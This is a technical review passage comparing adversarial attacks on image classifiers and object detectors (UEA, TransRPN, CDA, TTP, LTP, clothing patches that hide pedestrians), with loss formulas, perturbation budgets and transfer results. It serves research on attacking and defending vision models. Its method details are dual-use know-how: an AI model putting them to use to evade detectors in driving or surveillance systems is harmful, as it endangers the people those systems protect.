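Li, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *TransRPN*, object first that UEA is built for VGG-16 and doesn't apply to detectors with other backbones. They didn't run UEA on any such detector, so this was a reasonable but untested suspicion.

Chow and colleagues' second objection is that UEA's generator produces images of one fixed size. An attacker must enlarge a 300 by 300 pixel image to fit a detector that takes 512 by 512, but resizing blends neighbouring pixels and may weaken the perturbation. They blamed resizing for UEA's poor result on Faster R-CNN, its own surrogate. A generator built only from convolutions can avoid this limit because it can process images of other sizes, though a perturbation learned at one scale may work less well at another.

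### Attacking the proposal network's features

TransRPN attacks each image separately, without a trained generator, so it can alter an image at its original size. Its surrogate is the region proposal network (RPN), the first stage of Faster R-CNN. Li and colleagues chose the RPN because it predicts boxes and scores in a single pass, much as SSD and YOLO do, and they hoped an attack on it would also work on those two detectors.

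The attack lowers the average cosine similarity between the feature maps of the original image, $f_i$, and those of the altered image, $f'_i$:

$$L_{\text{feature}} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{f_i \cdot f'_i}{\|f_i\|\,\|f'_i\|}.$$

The loss is 1 for an unchanged image and falls as the features change direction. UEA pulls the features towards fixed random values, whereas TransRPN only pushes them away from their original direction. With VGG-16, Li and colleagues use the feature maps from layers conv3-3, conv4-3 and conv5-3. All three are in the backbone, so TransRPN is another attack on backbone features, despite its name. It lowers the loss with MI-FGSM, the momentum method, in at most 20 steps and with a perturbation limit of 15 on the 0 to 255 scale.

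Li and colleagues altered 1,000 photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes with 80 object classes, and ran nine detectors on them. These are the mAP scores, from 0 to 1, for eight of the nine:

| Detector | Backbone | Original images | Attack on VGG-16 RPN | Attack on ResNet-50 RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | VGG-16 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
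| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-152 | 0.63 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| SSD | VGG-16 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| SSD | ResNet-50 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| SSD | MobileNet | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| YOLOv2 | MobileNet | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| YOLOv3 | MobileNet | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

Random noise of the same size never lowered a detector's score by more than 0.03. An attack on VGG-16 can therefore carry over to quite different convolutional backbones, which supports UEA's choice of surrogate more than the first objection suggests. Perturbations made on ResNet-50 transferred less well to SSD and YOLO. Even the SSD with a ResNet-50 backbone scored 0.31 under them, compared with 0.16 under perturbations made on VGG-16, so in this experiment a shared backbone was neither necessary nor sufficient for a strong attack. Li and colleagues suspect that the skip connections in ResNet, which let signals bypass some layers, make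 its gradients less useful against other networks.

They also compared the feature loss with a loss that lowers the RPN's confidence in its correct proposals. On the VGG-16 RPN, the confidence loss alone cut the matching Faster R-CNN to 0.02 but left the ResNet-50 version at 0.36 and YOLOv3 at 0.34. Using both losses transferred worse than using the feature loss alone, leaving SSD with VGG-16 at 0.14 instead of 0.06. Every version had the same budget, so a looser limit can't explain the feature loss's advantage. The result suggests that UEA's class loss may have reduced its transfer, but Wei and colleagues didn't test this.

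In UEA's own setting, with 300-pixel photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, TransRPN reduced Faster R-CNN to 0.04 and SSD300 to 0.26, while UEA reduced them to 0.05 and 0.20. UEA's generator still transferred slightly better, but Chow and colleagues measured its changes at up to about 87, nearly six times TransRPN's limit.

Li and colleagues shrank the altered images by up to a quarter and padded the edges, and the detectors recovered only slightly. The test doesn't cover the doubling from 300 to 600 pixels that seems to have weakened UEA.

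### How much the backbone matters

More recent evidence comes from perturbations and patches that researchers optimised directly, without a generator. Chen and colleagues ran the most systematic test while building a defence for automated driving. They took six object detectors and five instance segmentation models, which outline each object as well as labelling it, and fine-tuned all eleven on the same road scenes. They then ran the PGD attack described earlier against each model and tested every model on every altered set of photographs.

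The table shows some of the results, with mAP in percent. Swin-T and PVT are transformer backbones, and the rest are convolutional. Mask R-CNN and Mask2Former are segmentation models.

| Tested model | Original images | Made against Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | Made against RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | Made against Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 30.2 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 8.8 |
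| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | 28.7 | 2.2 | 0.01 | 7.1 |
| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 19.8 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 30.3 | 7.5 | 3.2 | 14.5 |
| Faster R-CNN, Swin-T | 31.8 | 17.0 | 11.5 | 20.7 |
| RetinaNet, PVT | 29.8 | 12.8 | 7.5 | 18.2 |
| Mask2Former, Swin-T | 21.0 | 9.4 | 7.3 | 9.7 |

Images made to fool the ResNet-50 Faster R-CNN nearly disabled Mask R-CNN, which has the same backbone but does a different task. They had much less effect on the Faster R-CNN with a Swin-T backbone, which has the same design and task. Chen and colleagues conclude that the backbone matters more for transfer. The effect on detectors with a deeper backbone of the same type, such as ResNet-101, falls between these two.

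Attacks across backbone types can still do substantial damage. Images made against RetinaNet cut the score of its PVT version by three quarters. Sharing a backbone type also doesn't guarantee strong transfer, as images made against Mask2Former with Swin-T left the Swin-T Faster R-CNN at 22.4. These perturbations may simply have been weaker, since PGD was also least effective against Mask2Former itself, leaving it at 2.8.

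Even a perturbation that makes two models fail tends to cause different mistakes in each. The attack on Faster R-CNN made it report far more false objects than Mask R-CNN did, especially riders and motorcycles. The defence compares a detector's output with a segmentation model's, and flags an image if they agree on too few objects. When images were altered to fool one model of the pair, the defence rated a random altered image as more suspicious than a random clean one more than 85% of the time for every pair, and more than 95% of the time for most.

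### Patterns printed on clothing

Huang, Ren and colleagues (*AdvSerial*, 2026) designed clothing patterns that hide pedestrians from cameras mounted high above a street. Each pattern is an adversarial patch, which covers only part of the image but can use colors as strong as the attacker likes. Huang and colleagues optimised one pattern for each surrogate by changing the pattern's pixels directly, using rendered people in many poses. The pattern covered about 85% of the body.

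They then tested each pattern on detectors it wasn't made for. Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector described below, appears in their work as D-DETR.

| Surrogate | Victim | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO-v5 | YOLO-v2 | 87.05% |
| YOLO models | Faster R-CNN | 3.81% to 29.90% |
| YOLO models | D-DETR | 16.19% to 61.90% |
| D-DETR | YOLO models | 74.10% to 74.67% |

Attacks transfer best within the YOLO family, and transfer between two detectors depends heavily on which one is the surrogate. The choice of surrogate can therefore matter more than how similar the detectors are, since similarity is the same in both directions. The D-DETR result also doesn't fit a simple rule that attacks transfer better between detectors with the same type of backbone, because D-DETR uses ResNet-50 and the YOLO models use variants of Darknet. Huang and colleagues attribute the uneven transfer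 to differences in architecture and training objectives, but the detectors differ in too many ways to isolate a cause.

The Faster R-CNN range needs some caution. The maximum of 29.90% is hard to reconcile with a separate comparison in the same work, where the pattern made against YOLO-v2 succeeded against Faster R-CNN 76.62% to 79.24% of the time, depending on how accurate a box had to be to count as a detection. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) also reports successful transfer between YOLO models and Faster R-CNN in both directions. The minimum of 3.81% is no better than a plain white patch, which hid people from Faster R-CNN about 5% of the time in the separate comparison.

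Among newer YOLO models, YOLO-v8n still detected 63.81% of people with the YOLO-v2 pattern on their clothes, and YOLO-v10n detected 67.05%. YOLO-v12n, which uses attention in its backbone, detected 92.38%, only slightly fewer than with the older patterns that Huang and colleagues tried.

### Detection transformers

DETR, the first detection transformer, begins like other detectors, with a backbone that produces a feature map. An encoder then updates each position in the map using information from the others, through a mechanism called attention. A decoder reads the result with a fixed set of queries, each of which outputs one object or nothing. Deformable DETR and the later model DINO save computation by letting each position use information from only a few others.

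DETR has no region proposals, so UEA's class loss and attention weight have no direct counterpart in it, but UEA's feature loss might still disturb DETR's backbone features. *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) compares UEA with other attacks on detection transformers, and *Corrupting Attention* reproduces its figures. UEA lowered the mAP of DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone from 42.1 to 28.5, and that of DINO with a large Swin backbone from 56.8 to 50.7. DAG lowered them to 28.6 and 50.7.

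UEA's advantage over DAG on SSD300 thus disappears on these detectors. The transformer design or the perturbation budget may be the reason. The comparison lists a budget of 0.063 (about 16/255) for both attacks, and UEA normally makes much larger changes. It also lists 50 iterations for UEA, although UEA's generator needs only one forward pass, so it isn't clear how Yahn and colleagues ran it.

Detection transformers aren't hard to fool for an attacker with access to their parameters. *Corrupting Attention* introduces a per-image attack that scrambles the encoder's attention at positions where the model detects objects. With half UEA's listed budget and ten steps, it cuts the ResNet-50 DETR's score from 42.1 to 0.97. The attack also transfers between DETR and DINO when both have ResNet-50 backbones, lowering DINO's score from 49.2 to 12.19 and DETR's to 12.35.

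Transfer from transformers to convolutional detectors is less certain. Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, found that perturbations made against DETR readily fool its variants but are far less effective on Faster R-CNN. Huang and colleagues got 74% when transferring from D-DETR to YOLO, but they used a bold pattern over most of the body rather than a faint perturbation.

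### What this means for generators

A generator learns only from its surrogate's gradients, so one trained on a single backbone probably has the same weaknesses as these directly optimised attacks. It should do best on detectors with the same or a similar backbone. It may also work on other convolutional detectors, particularly if its loss targets features, but it can't be relied on against transformers. UEA's results on DETR and DINO fit this expectation. The rest is inferred from other kinds of attack. A generator has to find patterns that work across thousands of images, so its perturbations could transfer better or worse than ones fitted to a single image. Training against several different detectors at once could help, and the 2024 survey notes that it has helped other attacks on unseen detectors.

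*DynamicPAE* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a newer generator that covers recent designs. The network takes a scene as input and produces a small patch to hide a person in it, in about 11 milliseconds on a laptop. Hu and colleagues tested the generator on the same detector they trained it on. On COCO photographs, it lowered average precision for people from 0.864 to 0.331 on YOLOv8-n and from 0.920 to 0.383 on Faster R-CNN. On RT-DETR-L, a fast detection transformer, average precision fell only from 0.942 to 0.756 at the same setting, and to 0.573 when they ignored how visible the patch was.

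In Hu and colleagues' transfer tests, their generator beat rival patches by 18.4 percentage points when RT-DETR-L was the surrogate. When the small YOLOv5-s was the surrogate, a directly optimised patch called T-SEA beat the generator by 6.2 points. Hu and colleagues didn't design the generator for transfer and leave that to future work.

The decisive test of generators that alter the whole image, as UEA does, still seems to be missing. A study would need to train a current generator against one detector under a fixed perturbation budget, then run the same altered images on recent YOLO and DETR-type detectors with other backbones.

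## Perturbations learned from paintings that fool photo classifiers

The generators described so far learned from the kind of picture they would later alter. GAP, for example, trained on ImageNet photographs, and UEA on everyday photographs with labelled objects. An attacker may not have such pictures, or may not know what the victim model trained on. In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019), Naseer, Khan and colleagues therefore trained generators on about 80,000 paintings, 50,000 comics images or 10,000 chest X-rays, and used them to alter ImageNet photographs. Later papers call this method the cross-domain attack, or CDA.

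All the victim models were image classifiers. The experiments include no object detectors and no face recognition systems.

### How the generator trains

CDA needs a generator and a pretrained classifier, which serves as the surrogate model. Naseer and colleagues call the classifier a "discriminator", which is confusing because it doesn't judge whether pictures look real and its weights stay fixed.

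For each training image, such as a painting, the generator outputs a new image that can differ from the original by any amount. A clipping step then brings every color value within the perturbation budget of the original. The frozen classifier scores both the original and the clipped image. The loss uses both sets of scores, and its gradients update only the generator's weights.

The clipping step is

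$$x' = \mathrm{clip}\big(\min(x + \epsilon,\; \max(G_\theta(x),\; x - \epsilon))\big),$$

where the outer clip keeps the result within the valid range of pixel values. With a budget of 10, if a value in the original is 100 and the generator outputs 240, the altered image gets 110. If the generator outputs 96, the altered image gets 96.

GAP instead enforced its budget by shrinking the whole perturbation until its largest value fit. With a limit of 10, GAP would shrink changes of 140 and 14 to 10 and 1. Clipping would reduce both to 10, which uses more of the budget.

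Training needs no human labels, because Naseer and colleagues can use the classifier's label for the unaltered version of each image as the correct label $y$. An ImageNet classifier has no category for a portrait in oils, but it will still assign a label, perhaps "cloak", and the generator learns to move the classifier's output away from that label.

### The relativistic loss

An ordinary untargeted attack tries to raise the cross-entropy loss on the altered image. Let $a'_i$ be the raw score that the classifier gives class $i$ on that image, and $p'_i$ the probability it computes from the scores:

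$$\mathrm{CE} = -\log p'_y = -a'_y + \log \sum_k e^{a'_k}, \qquad p'_i = \frac{e^{a'_i}}{\sum_k e^{a'_k}}.$$

Differentiating with respect to each score gives

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{CE}}{\partial a'_i} = p'_i - [i = y],$$

where $[i = y]$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. For the correct class, the gradient is therefore $p'_y - 1$. If the classifier is 99.9% sure of the correct answer, this is only −0.001. The attack gets its weakest signal on exactly those images where it still has the most work to do.

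CDA replaces the scores with the change in the scores. If $a_i$ is the score on the unaltered image, the relativistic cross-entropy is

$$\mathrm{RCE} = -\log r_y, \qquad r_i = \frac{e^{a'_i - a_i}}{\sum_k e^{a'_k - a_k}}.$$

The generator can't affect the scores on the unaltered image, so they count as constants, and the same differentiation gives

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{RCE}}{\partial a'_i} = r_i - [i = y].$$

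The two gradients have the same form, but $r_y$ depends on how far the scores have moved, not on how confident the classifier is. For example, a three-class classifier might give a clean image the scores 8, 1 and 0, where the first class is correct. Before the generator changes the image, the altered scores equal the clean ones, so all three differences are 0 and each $r_i$ is 1/3.

| | Correct class | Second class | Third class |
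|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.9988 | 0.0009 | 0.0003 |
| Ordinary gradient | −0.001 | 0.0009 | 0.0003 |
| Relativistic gradient | −0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The relativistic gradient on the correct class is more than 500 times as large. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, it would start at −0.999, because each $r_i$ would be 1/1,000.

The relativistic gradient's advantage shrinks as the attack succeeds. Suppose the classifier now gives the altered image scores of 3, 5 and 2, so it picks the second class. The ordinary gradient on the correct class has grown in magnitude to −0.89, and the relativistic one is about −1.

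Naseer and colleagues measured both gradients on 100 images while attacking VGG-16 with MI-FGSM. The relativistic gradients were larger, but size probably isn't the whole explanation. They trained the generator with Adam, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, so making every gradient 500 times larger would change little. The balance between images in a batch may matter more. Under the ordinary loss, one image that already confuses the classifier can outweigh several hundred that don't, whereas the relativistic loss also gives unfooled images a strong signal.

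The direction also differs. In the example, the ordinary loss pushes up the second class nearly three times as hard as the third, because the surrogate already ranked it higher. The relativistic loss starts by pushing both equally. This equal push could help the attack transfer, because another classifier may rank a different class second, but the experiments don't test that.

### Does the loss learn something independent of the domain?

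Naseer and colleagues also claim, more loosely, that comparing altered and unaltered images gives the generator a "contrastive" signal that doesn't depend on the kind of pictures it trains on. The derivation above doesn't imply this. The gradient would be just as large if the attacker trained on photographs.

They tested the loss by training two generators on paintings against ResNet-152, one with each loss. These are the fooling rates of the two generators on ImageNet photographs, in percent, with other classifiers as victims:

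| Loss | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | SqueezeNet | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.21 | 78.96 | 69.32 | 66.45 |
| Relativistic | 86.95 | 85.88 | 77.81 | 75.21 |

The relativistic loss raises the fooling rate on every network by 7 to 9 points. But a generator trained only on paintings with the ordinary loss already fooled these classifiers on 66% to 79% of photographs, so most of the transfer from paintings to photographs doesn't depend on the relativistic loss. To show that the loss helps specifically with a change of domain, the ablation would need to find a larger gain for generators trained on paintings than for generators trained on photographs, and it doesn't include that comparison.

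Another experiment gives the claim some support. Naseer and colleagues split ImageNet into two sets of 500 classes, trained networks from scratch on each, and found that perturbations learned with the relativistic loss transferred better to unseen classes. But both sets contain photographs, so the change between them is much smaller than the change from X-rays to photographs.

Gu and colleagues write only that the loss "is believed to" provide a signal independent of the data. In *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, however, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) argue that any loss on a classifier's final scores is tied to that classifier's domain and may make the generator overfit to it. They therefore train their generator to disturb features in the middle of the network.

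### Paintings as training data

"Cross-domain" can mean that an attack's training images come from another domain or that its surrogate classifier does. These conditions are very different, and CDA's highest scores come from changing only the training images.

The next table gives fooling rates on ImageNet photographs at a budget of 10. All the surrogates are ImageNet classifiers. UAP is an older attack that computes a universal perturbation from ImageNet photographs.

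| Surrogate | Attack | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CDA, paintings | 99.58 | 98.97 | 47.90 |
| VGG-16 | CDA, comics | 99.83 | 99.56 | 58.18 |
| VGG-16 | CDA, photographs | 99.75 | 99.44 | 52.64 |
| VGG-16 | UAP | 78.30 | 73.10 | 63.40 |
| ResNet-152 | CDA, paintings | 86.95 | 85.88 | 98.03 |
| ResNet-152 | CDA, comics | 88.94 | 88.84 | 94.18 |
| ResNet-152 | CDA, photographs | 95.40 | 93.26 | 99.02 |
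| ResNet-152 | UAP | 47.00 | 45.50 | 84.00 |

A generator trained on paintings against VGG-16 changes the label of about 99% of photographs on both VGG-16 and its close relative VGG-19. At a perturbation budget of 7, GAP had a fooling rate of only 66.9% on VGG-16 even though it trained on photographs, compared with 95.31% for CDA trained on paintings.

The choice of training pictures makes little difference. Against VGG-16, comics did slightly better than photographs on all three victim models. Against ResNet-152, photographs did best, beating paintings by up to 8 points.

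One reason is that the attacker still relies on knowledge of photographs. The frozen classifier learned from 1.2 million of them, and the generator learns only from that classifier's gradients. The paintings just give the generator something to alter. These results show that an attacker with a suitable classifier doesn't need the data it was trained on, but the attacker may still need some model of the victim's domain.

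### An X-ray classifier as surrogate

Naseer and colleagues tested the harder condition by using CheXNet as the surrogate. CheXNet is a DenseNet-121 trained to diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays, so its labels are unrelated to ImageNet's. They compared the generators with random noise under the same budget, because noise alone changes many labels. The table again gives fooling rates on ImageNet photographs.

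| Training images | Budget | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random noise) | 10 | 23.59 | 18.06 | 17.05 |
| Paintings | 10 | 47.12 | 31.52 | 29.00 |
| Chest X-rays | 10 | 40.81 | 22.00 | 20.53 |
| None (random noise) | 32 | 61.07 | 47.21 | 39.90 |
| Paintings | 32 | 87.08 | 69.05 | 63.78 |
| Chest X-rays | 32 | 88.12 | 62.17 | 59.49 |

At a perturbation budget of 10, the generator trained on paintings fools VGG-19 on 47.12% of photographs, about twice the rate for noise but less than half the rate it reaches with an ImageNet surrogate. When both the training images and the surrogate are medical, the attack beats noise by 17 points on VGG-19 but by only about 4 on the other two networks. One of those two, a DenseNet-121, was the hardest network to fool even though it has the same architecture as CheXNet, the medical surrogate.

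Generators that learned from medical images had success rates of 20.53% to 40.81% at this budget, although the abstract gives about 99% for generators that learned from paintings, cartoons or medical images.

The paper's conclusion also gives a rate of about 88% for a generator trained on chest X-rays, which is the VGG-19 result at a budget of 32. Noise of that size already changes 61.07% of the labels. The generator beats noise in every case, so training it on a medical classifier does help it fool photo classifiers, but the effect is modest unless the changes are large. Zhang, Li and colleagues also call its transfer "moderate".

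### From VGG to ResNet and back

With ImageNet surrogates, a generator trained on paintings against ResNet-152 fools VGG-16 on 86.95% of photographs, but one trained against VGG-16 fools ResNet-152 on 47.90%.

That is well below the 63.40% of the older universal perturbation (UAP), even though CDA, unlike UAP, can adapt its changes to each picture. CDA also scores lower than UAP when trained on comics or photographs. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, CDA reaches 40.98% on ResNet-152 after training on paintings, and UAP reaches 58.00%. Naseer and colleagues describe their method as the new state of the art for both white-box and black-box attacks, but in their own results UAP does better in attacks from a VGG network on ResNet-152.

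How well a surrogate works evidently depends on the attack as well as on the pair of networks, so these results don't show that ResNet-152 is generally a better surrogate than VGG-16 or harder to fool. UAP transfers better from VGG-16 to ResNet-152 (63.40%) than from ResNet-152 to VGG-16 (47.00%), and so did the universal perturbations from GAP. Li and colleagues also found VGG-16 the better surrogate when they attacked detectors.

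CDA transferred much better with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a budget of 16. Naseer and colleagues compared it on 1,000 photographs with TI-DIM, then a leading per-image attack, which adds random resizing and smoothed gradients to the momentum method. On average, TI-DIM fooled three other ordinary networks, including a version of ResNet-152, on 67.9% of photographs, while the generator trained on paintings fooled them on 99.5%. The difference is about 32 percentage points; the "absolute gain of 46.6%" reported in the paper is a relative gain. Per-image attacks have since improved. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, CDA averaged 69.6%, well below the best per-image attack.

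### Networks trained to resist attacks

In adversarial training, a common defence, developers add correctly labelled adversarial examples to a network's training data so that it learns to classify them. CDA did less well against networks trained this way until Naseer and colleagues made two changes.

The first was to blur the generator's output slightly before clipping it to the budget. They used a Gaussian filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the 3 by 3 square of pixels centred on it. The table shows the results with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a budget of 16. The last two columns are for adversarially trained networks.

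| Attack | Inception-v4 | ResNet-152 | Inception-v3, defended | Inception-ResNet-v2, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TI-DIM | 75.2 | 59.2 | 46.9 | 37.4 |
| CDA, paintings | 99.7 | 98.9 | 69.3 | 64.8 |
| CDA, paintings, blurred | 98.5 | 93.6 | 85.2 | 75.9 |

Blurring lowers the attack's success rate by 1 to 5 points on the ordinary networks and raises it by 11 to 16 on the defended ones. A wider filter weakens the attack on both kinds of network, because it leaves too little of the pattern. Smoothing the gradients similarly helped a per-image attack, raising the success rate of TI-DIM's predecessor on the defended Inception-v3 from 24.2% to 46.9%.

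The second change was to stop training early. As training went on, the perturbations worked better on an ordinary Inception-ResNet-v2 and worse on its adversarially trained version. The generator produces smooth patterns early in training and patterns with strong local detail later. This detail transfers well to ordinary networks, but the defended networks seem to have learned to ignore it. Naseer and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the generator gradually converges on the kind of perturbation adversarial training has already covered because the surrogate is an ordinary network.

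They therefore trained for ten passes through the data when attacking ordinary networks, and stopped at the best point when attacking defended ones. They don't say how they chose that point. An attacker would need some adversarially trained network to test on. If the point was chosen using the victim networks themselves, the figures for defended networks are somewhat optimistic.

Naseer and colleagues also used a different set of 5,000 photographs to measure how much the attack raised each network's error rate, which excludes mistakes the network was already making. The blurred version raised the defended Inception-v3's error rate by 47.8 percentage points at the same budget, much less than the 85.2% success rate suggests.

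### Making classifiers give a chosen label

CDA can also aim for a particular wrong label $t$. For this, Naseer and colleagues minimise

$$\mathrm{CE}(a', t) + \mathrm{CE}(a, y).$$

The second term measures how well the frozen classifier labels the unaltered image. The generator can't change that, so the term is constant and contributes no gradient. As written, the targeted version of CDA trains on ordinary cross-entropy and has none of the relativistic loss's advantages.

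Most of the same group designed a separate targeted attack, Transferable Targeted Perturbations (TTP), in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2021). TTP trains a generator to make altered images produce the same range of outputs as real pictures of the target class. The group argues that a generator that learns only to cross the surrogate's boundary between two classes won't transfer well, because that boundary differs from one classifier to another.

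Suppose the surrogate typically gives real fire trucks 85% for "fire truck", 8% for "tow truck" and small amounts for other vehicles. TTP trains the generator to reproduce that whole profile. If $P'$ stands for the surrogate's outputs on altered images and $Q$ for its outputs on real pictures of the target class, the main loss is

$$L = D_{KL}(P' \,\|\, Q) + D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, P'),$$

where $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It gives different results depending on which distribution comes first, so TTP adds both versions.

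A second term applies the same loss to copies of the training images that have been rotated, cropped, flipped or recolored, so that the generator learns patterns that still work after such changes. A third term uses the surrogate to compare how similar the altered images are to one another with how similar real pictures of the target class are to one another. TTP also applies the 3 by 3 blur throughout training.

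For each target class, Naseer and colleagues used 1,300 pictures of that class and 50,000 other images. TTP can match the features of a network trained on unlabelled pictures, so it doesn't need a classifier trained on labelled ones. Even without one, it transferred better than GAP and CDA did with one.

The next table gives the percentage of photographs that received the chosen label, averaged over ten target classes, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16. DIM is TI-DIM without the smoothed gradients.

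| Attack | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIM, per image | 9.14 | 15.47 | 12.45 |
| GAP | 58.47 | 71.72 | 64.89 |
| CDA | 64.58 | 73.57 | 70.30 |
| TTP | 78.15 | 81.64 | 80.56 |
| TTP, trained on paintings | 73.09 | 84.76 | 76.27 |

These are high rates for a targeted attack. Altering paintings in training again works about as well as altering photographs, although the attacker still needs real pictures of the target class. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, TTP reached only 27.18% on ResNet-152, compared with 5.73% for CDA.

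Adversarial training stopped TTP almost completely. On a ResNet-50 trained to withstand pixel changes of at most 1 on the 0 to 255 scale, TTP succeeded 0.56% of the time, even though it could change pixels by up to 16. The training lowered the network's accuracy on unaltered photographs from 76.15% to 72.05%.

### Better gradients or better matching?

Later work suggests that matching the target class matters less than it seemed, and that the gradient of the ordinary loss held back earlier targeted attacks. *On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020), whose revised version covers TTP, points out that the gradient on the target class's score is $p_t - 1$, which shrinks towards zero as the surrogate becomes sure of the target label. The ordinary loss therefore weakens an untargeted attack mainly at the start, when the classifier is sure of the correct label, and a targeted attack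 mainly towards the end.

They fix this by raising the target's raw score $z_t$ directly, using the loss $-z_t$, whose gradient is always −1. They also found that researchers usually stopped per-image attacks after 20 steps or fewer, too early for targeted ones. They report that with this loss and more steps, simple per-image attacks outperform TTP without training any generator. The very low score for DIM in the table above may therefore reflect how researchers ran such attacks more than what the attacks can do.

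Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Logit Margin Matters*, tested the same idea on generators. They kept TTP's setup but replaced its losses with cross-entropy, after dividing all the scores by 5. The division helps because the generator keeps widening the target's lead even when that lead is already large. With two classes and a target lead of 10 points, the gradient on the target's score is about −0.00005 without the division. With it, the lead shrinks to 2 points and the gradient is about −0.02. A wider lead on the surrogate makes another classifier more likely to choose the target too.

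Averaged over the four networks that the generators hadn't trained against, the success rates were 76.0% with plain cross-entropy, 79.7% with TTP's losses and 90.2% with the divided scores. Matching the target class added less than 4 points to plain cross-entropy, while fixing the gradient added 14 and required no pictures of the target class. When the generators trained on paintings, the success rate was also higher with the divided scores (87.4%) than with TTP's losses (77.5%). These results make the gradient explanation more plausible than the idea of a domain-independent signal, though they don't prove that the relativistic loss works for the same reason in untargeted attacks.

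According to *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024), TTP's perturbations look more suspicious to people than the noise-like perturbations of per-image attacks. TTP also requires an attacker to train a separate generator for every combination of surrogate and target class, so covering ImageNet's labels with a single surrogate takes 1,000 generators, according to *Everywhere Attack* (2025).

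## Generators trained on classifier features and tested on detectors

UEA trained its generator against an object detector, while CDA trained against classifiers and attacked only classifiers. If a generator trained on an ordinary photo classifier also worked on detectors, an attacker could fool a detector without using one in training.

An early paper, *Traits & Transferability of Adversarial Examples against Instance Segmentation & Object Detection* (2018), reports that adversarial images made against ImageNet classifiers had no visible effect on Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet. Its explanation is that a detector in effect crops the image around each object, which ruins the perturbation.

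Nakka and Salzmann got a very different result in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* (2021). The generator they trained against an image classifier cut the average mAP of four SSD detectors from 62.7 to 5.0. Their method, usually called LTP, attacks the classifier's feature maps and does not use its labels.

### How LTP trains

LTP uses the same generator design and clipping step as CDA, but replaces the relativistic loss. The frozen classifier computes the feature maps of the original image $x$ and the clipped altered image $x'$ at one chosen layer $l$. The generator's weights then change to increase

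$$L_{\text{feature}} = \| f_l(x) - f_l(x') \|_F^2,$$

which is the sum of the squared differences between the two feature maps. If a tiny feature map holds the values 3 and 1 for the original image and 5 and 0 for the altered one, the loss is 4 + 1 = 5.

This formula doesn't involve classes. CDA needed the classifier's own prediction in place of the correct label, but LTP never uses the classifier's final layers. Unlike UEA's feature loss, which pulls the features towards fixed random values, LTP's loss can move them in any direction, as long as they move far.

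Squaring the differences favours a few large changes over many small ones. Changing one value by 10 adds 100 to the loss, while changing ten values by 1 each adds 10. This may be why Nakka and Salzmann found that LTP strongly affects a few of the layer's filters (the small pattern detectors that produce its feature maps) and suppresses the others or leaves them unchanged. The perturbations look like a texture repeated across the image. Cropping should weaken a repeating texture less than a pattern fitted to the whole image, though Nakka and Salzmann didn't test this.

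Nakka, LTP's first author, and Alahi (2025) later criticized LTP and a similar attack in *NAT* for mostly disrupting neurons tied to a single concept, such as a circular text pattern. NAT instead trains separate generators, each against one neuron.

### Why attack the middle of the network?

In a convolutional network, layers near the input respond to colors and edges, middle layers to textures, and layers near the output to whole objects. The layers near the output therefore depend more on the task. Nakka and Salzmann found similar texture filters in the middle layers of networks with different designs and tasks.

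This gives a plausible reason for transfer to detectors. An attack on mid-layer features targets features that detectors are likely to share with classifiers, whereas an attack on class scores targets a classifier's final layers, which detectors lack.

In *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations Supplementary Material*, Nakka and Salzmann also measured how similarly pairs of classifiers represent the same 500 photographs, on a scale from 0 to 1. A middle layer of VGG-16 and one of DenseNet-121 scored 0.75, while the last layers they compared scored 0.45. For ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121, however, the last layers scored 0.74, close to the 0.76 of the middle layers that LTP attacks, and some earlier layers scored up to 0.83. Similarity alone therefore doesn't explain the choice of middle layers. They add that attacks on early layers need larger perturbations. This comparison included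 only classifiers, not detectors.

Nakka and Salzmann provide better evidence, because they trained generators against individual layers at different depths of five classifiers, then tested the generators on other classifiers and on detectors. For each classifier, the same middle layer worked best in nearly every case. For VGG-16 it was conv4-1, the eighth of 13 convolutional layers, which lies between the two layers that UEA attacks. An attacker can therefore choose the layer by testing on classifiers and expect it to work reasonably well on detectors.

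With a budget of 10, LTP fooled classifiers it hadn't trained against on 86.8% of photographs, compared with 76.5% for CDA and 73.5% for GAP. With a chest X-ray classifier as the surrogate, the averages were 68.5% for LTP, 59.0% for GAP and 50.0% for CDA. CDA's last place counts against the idea that its relativistic loss provides a domain-independent signal.

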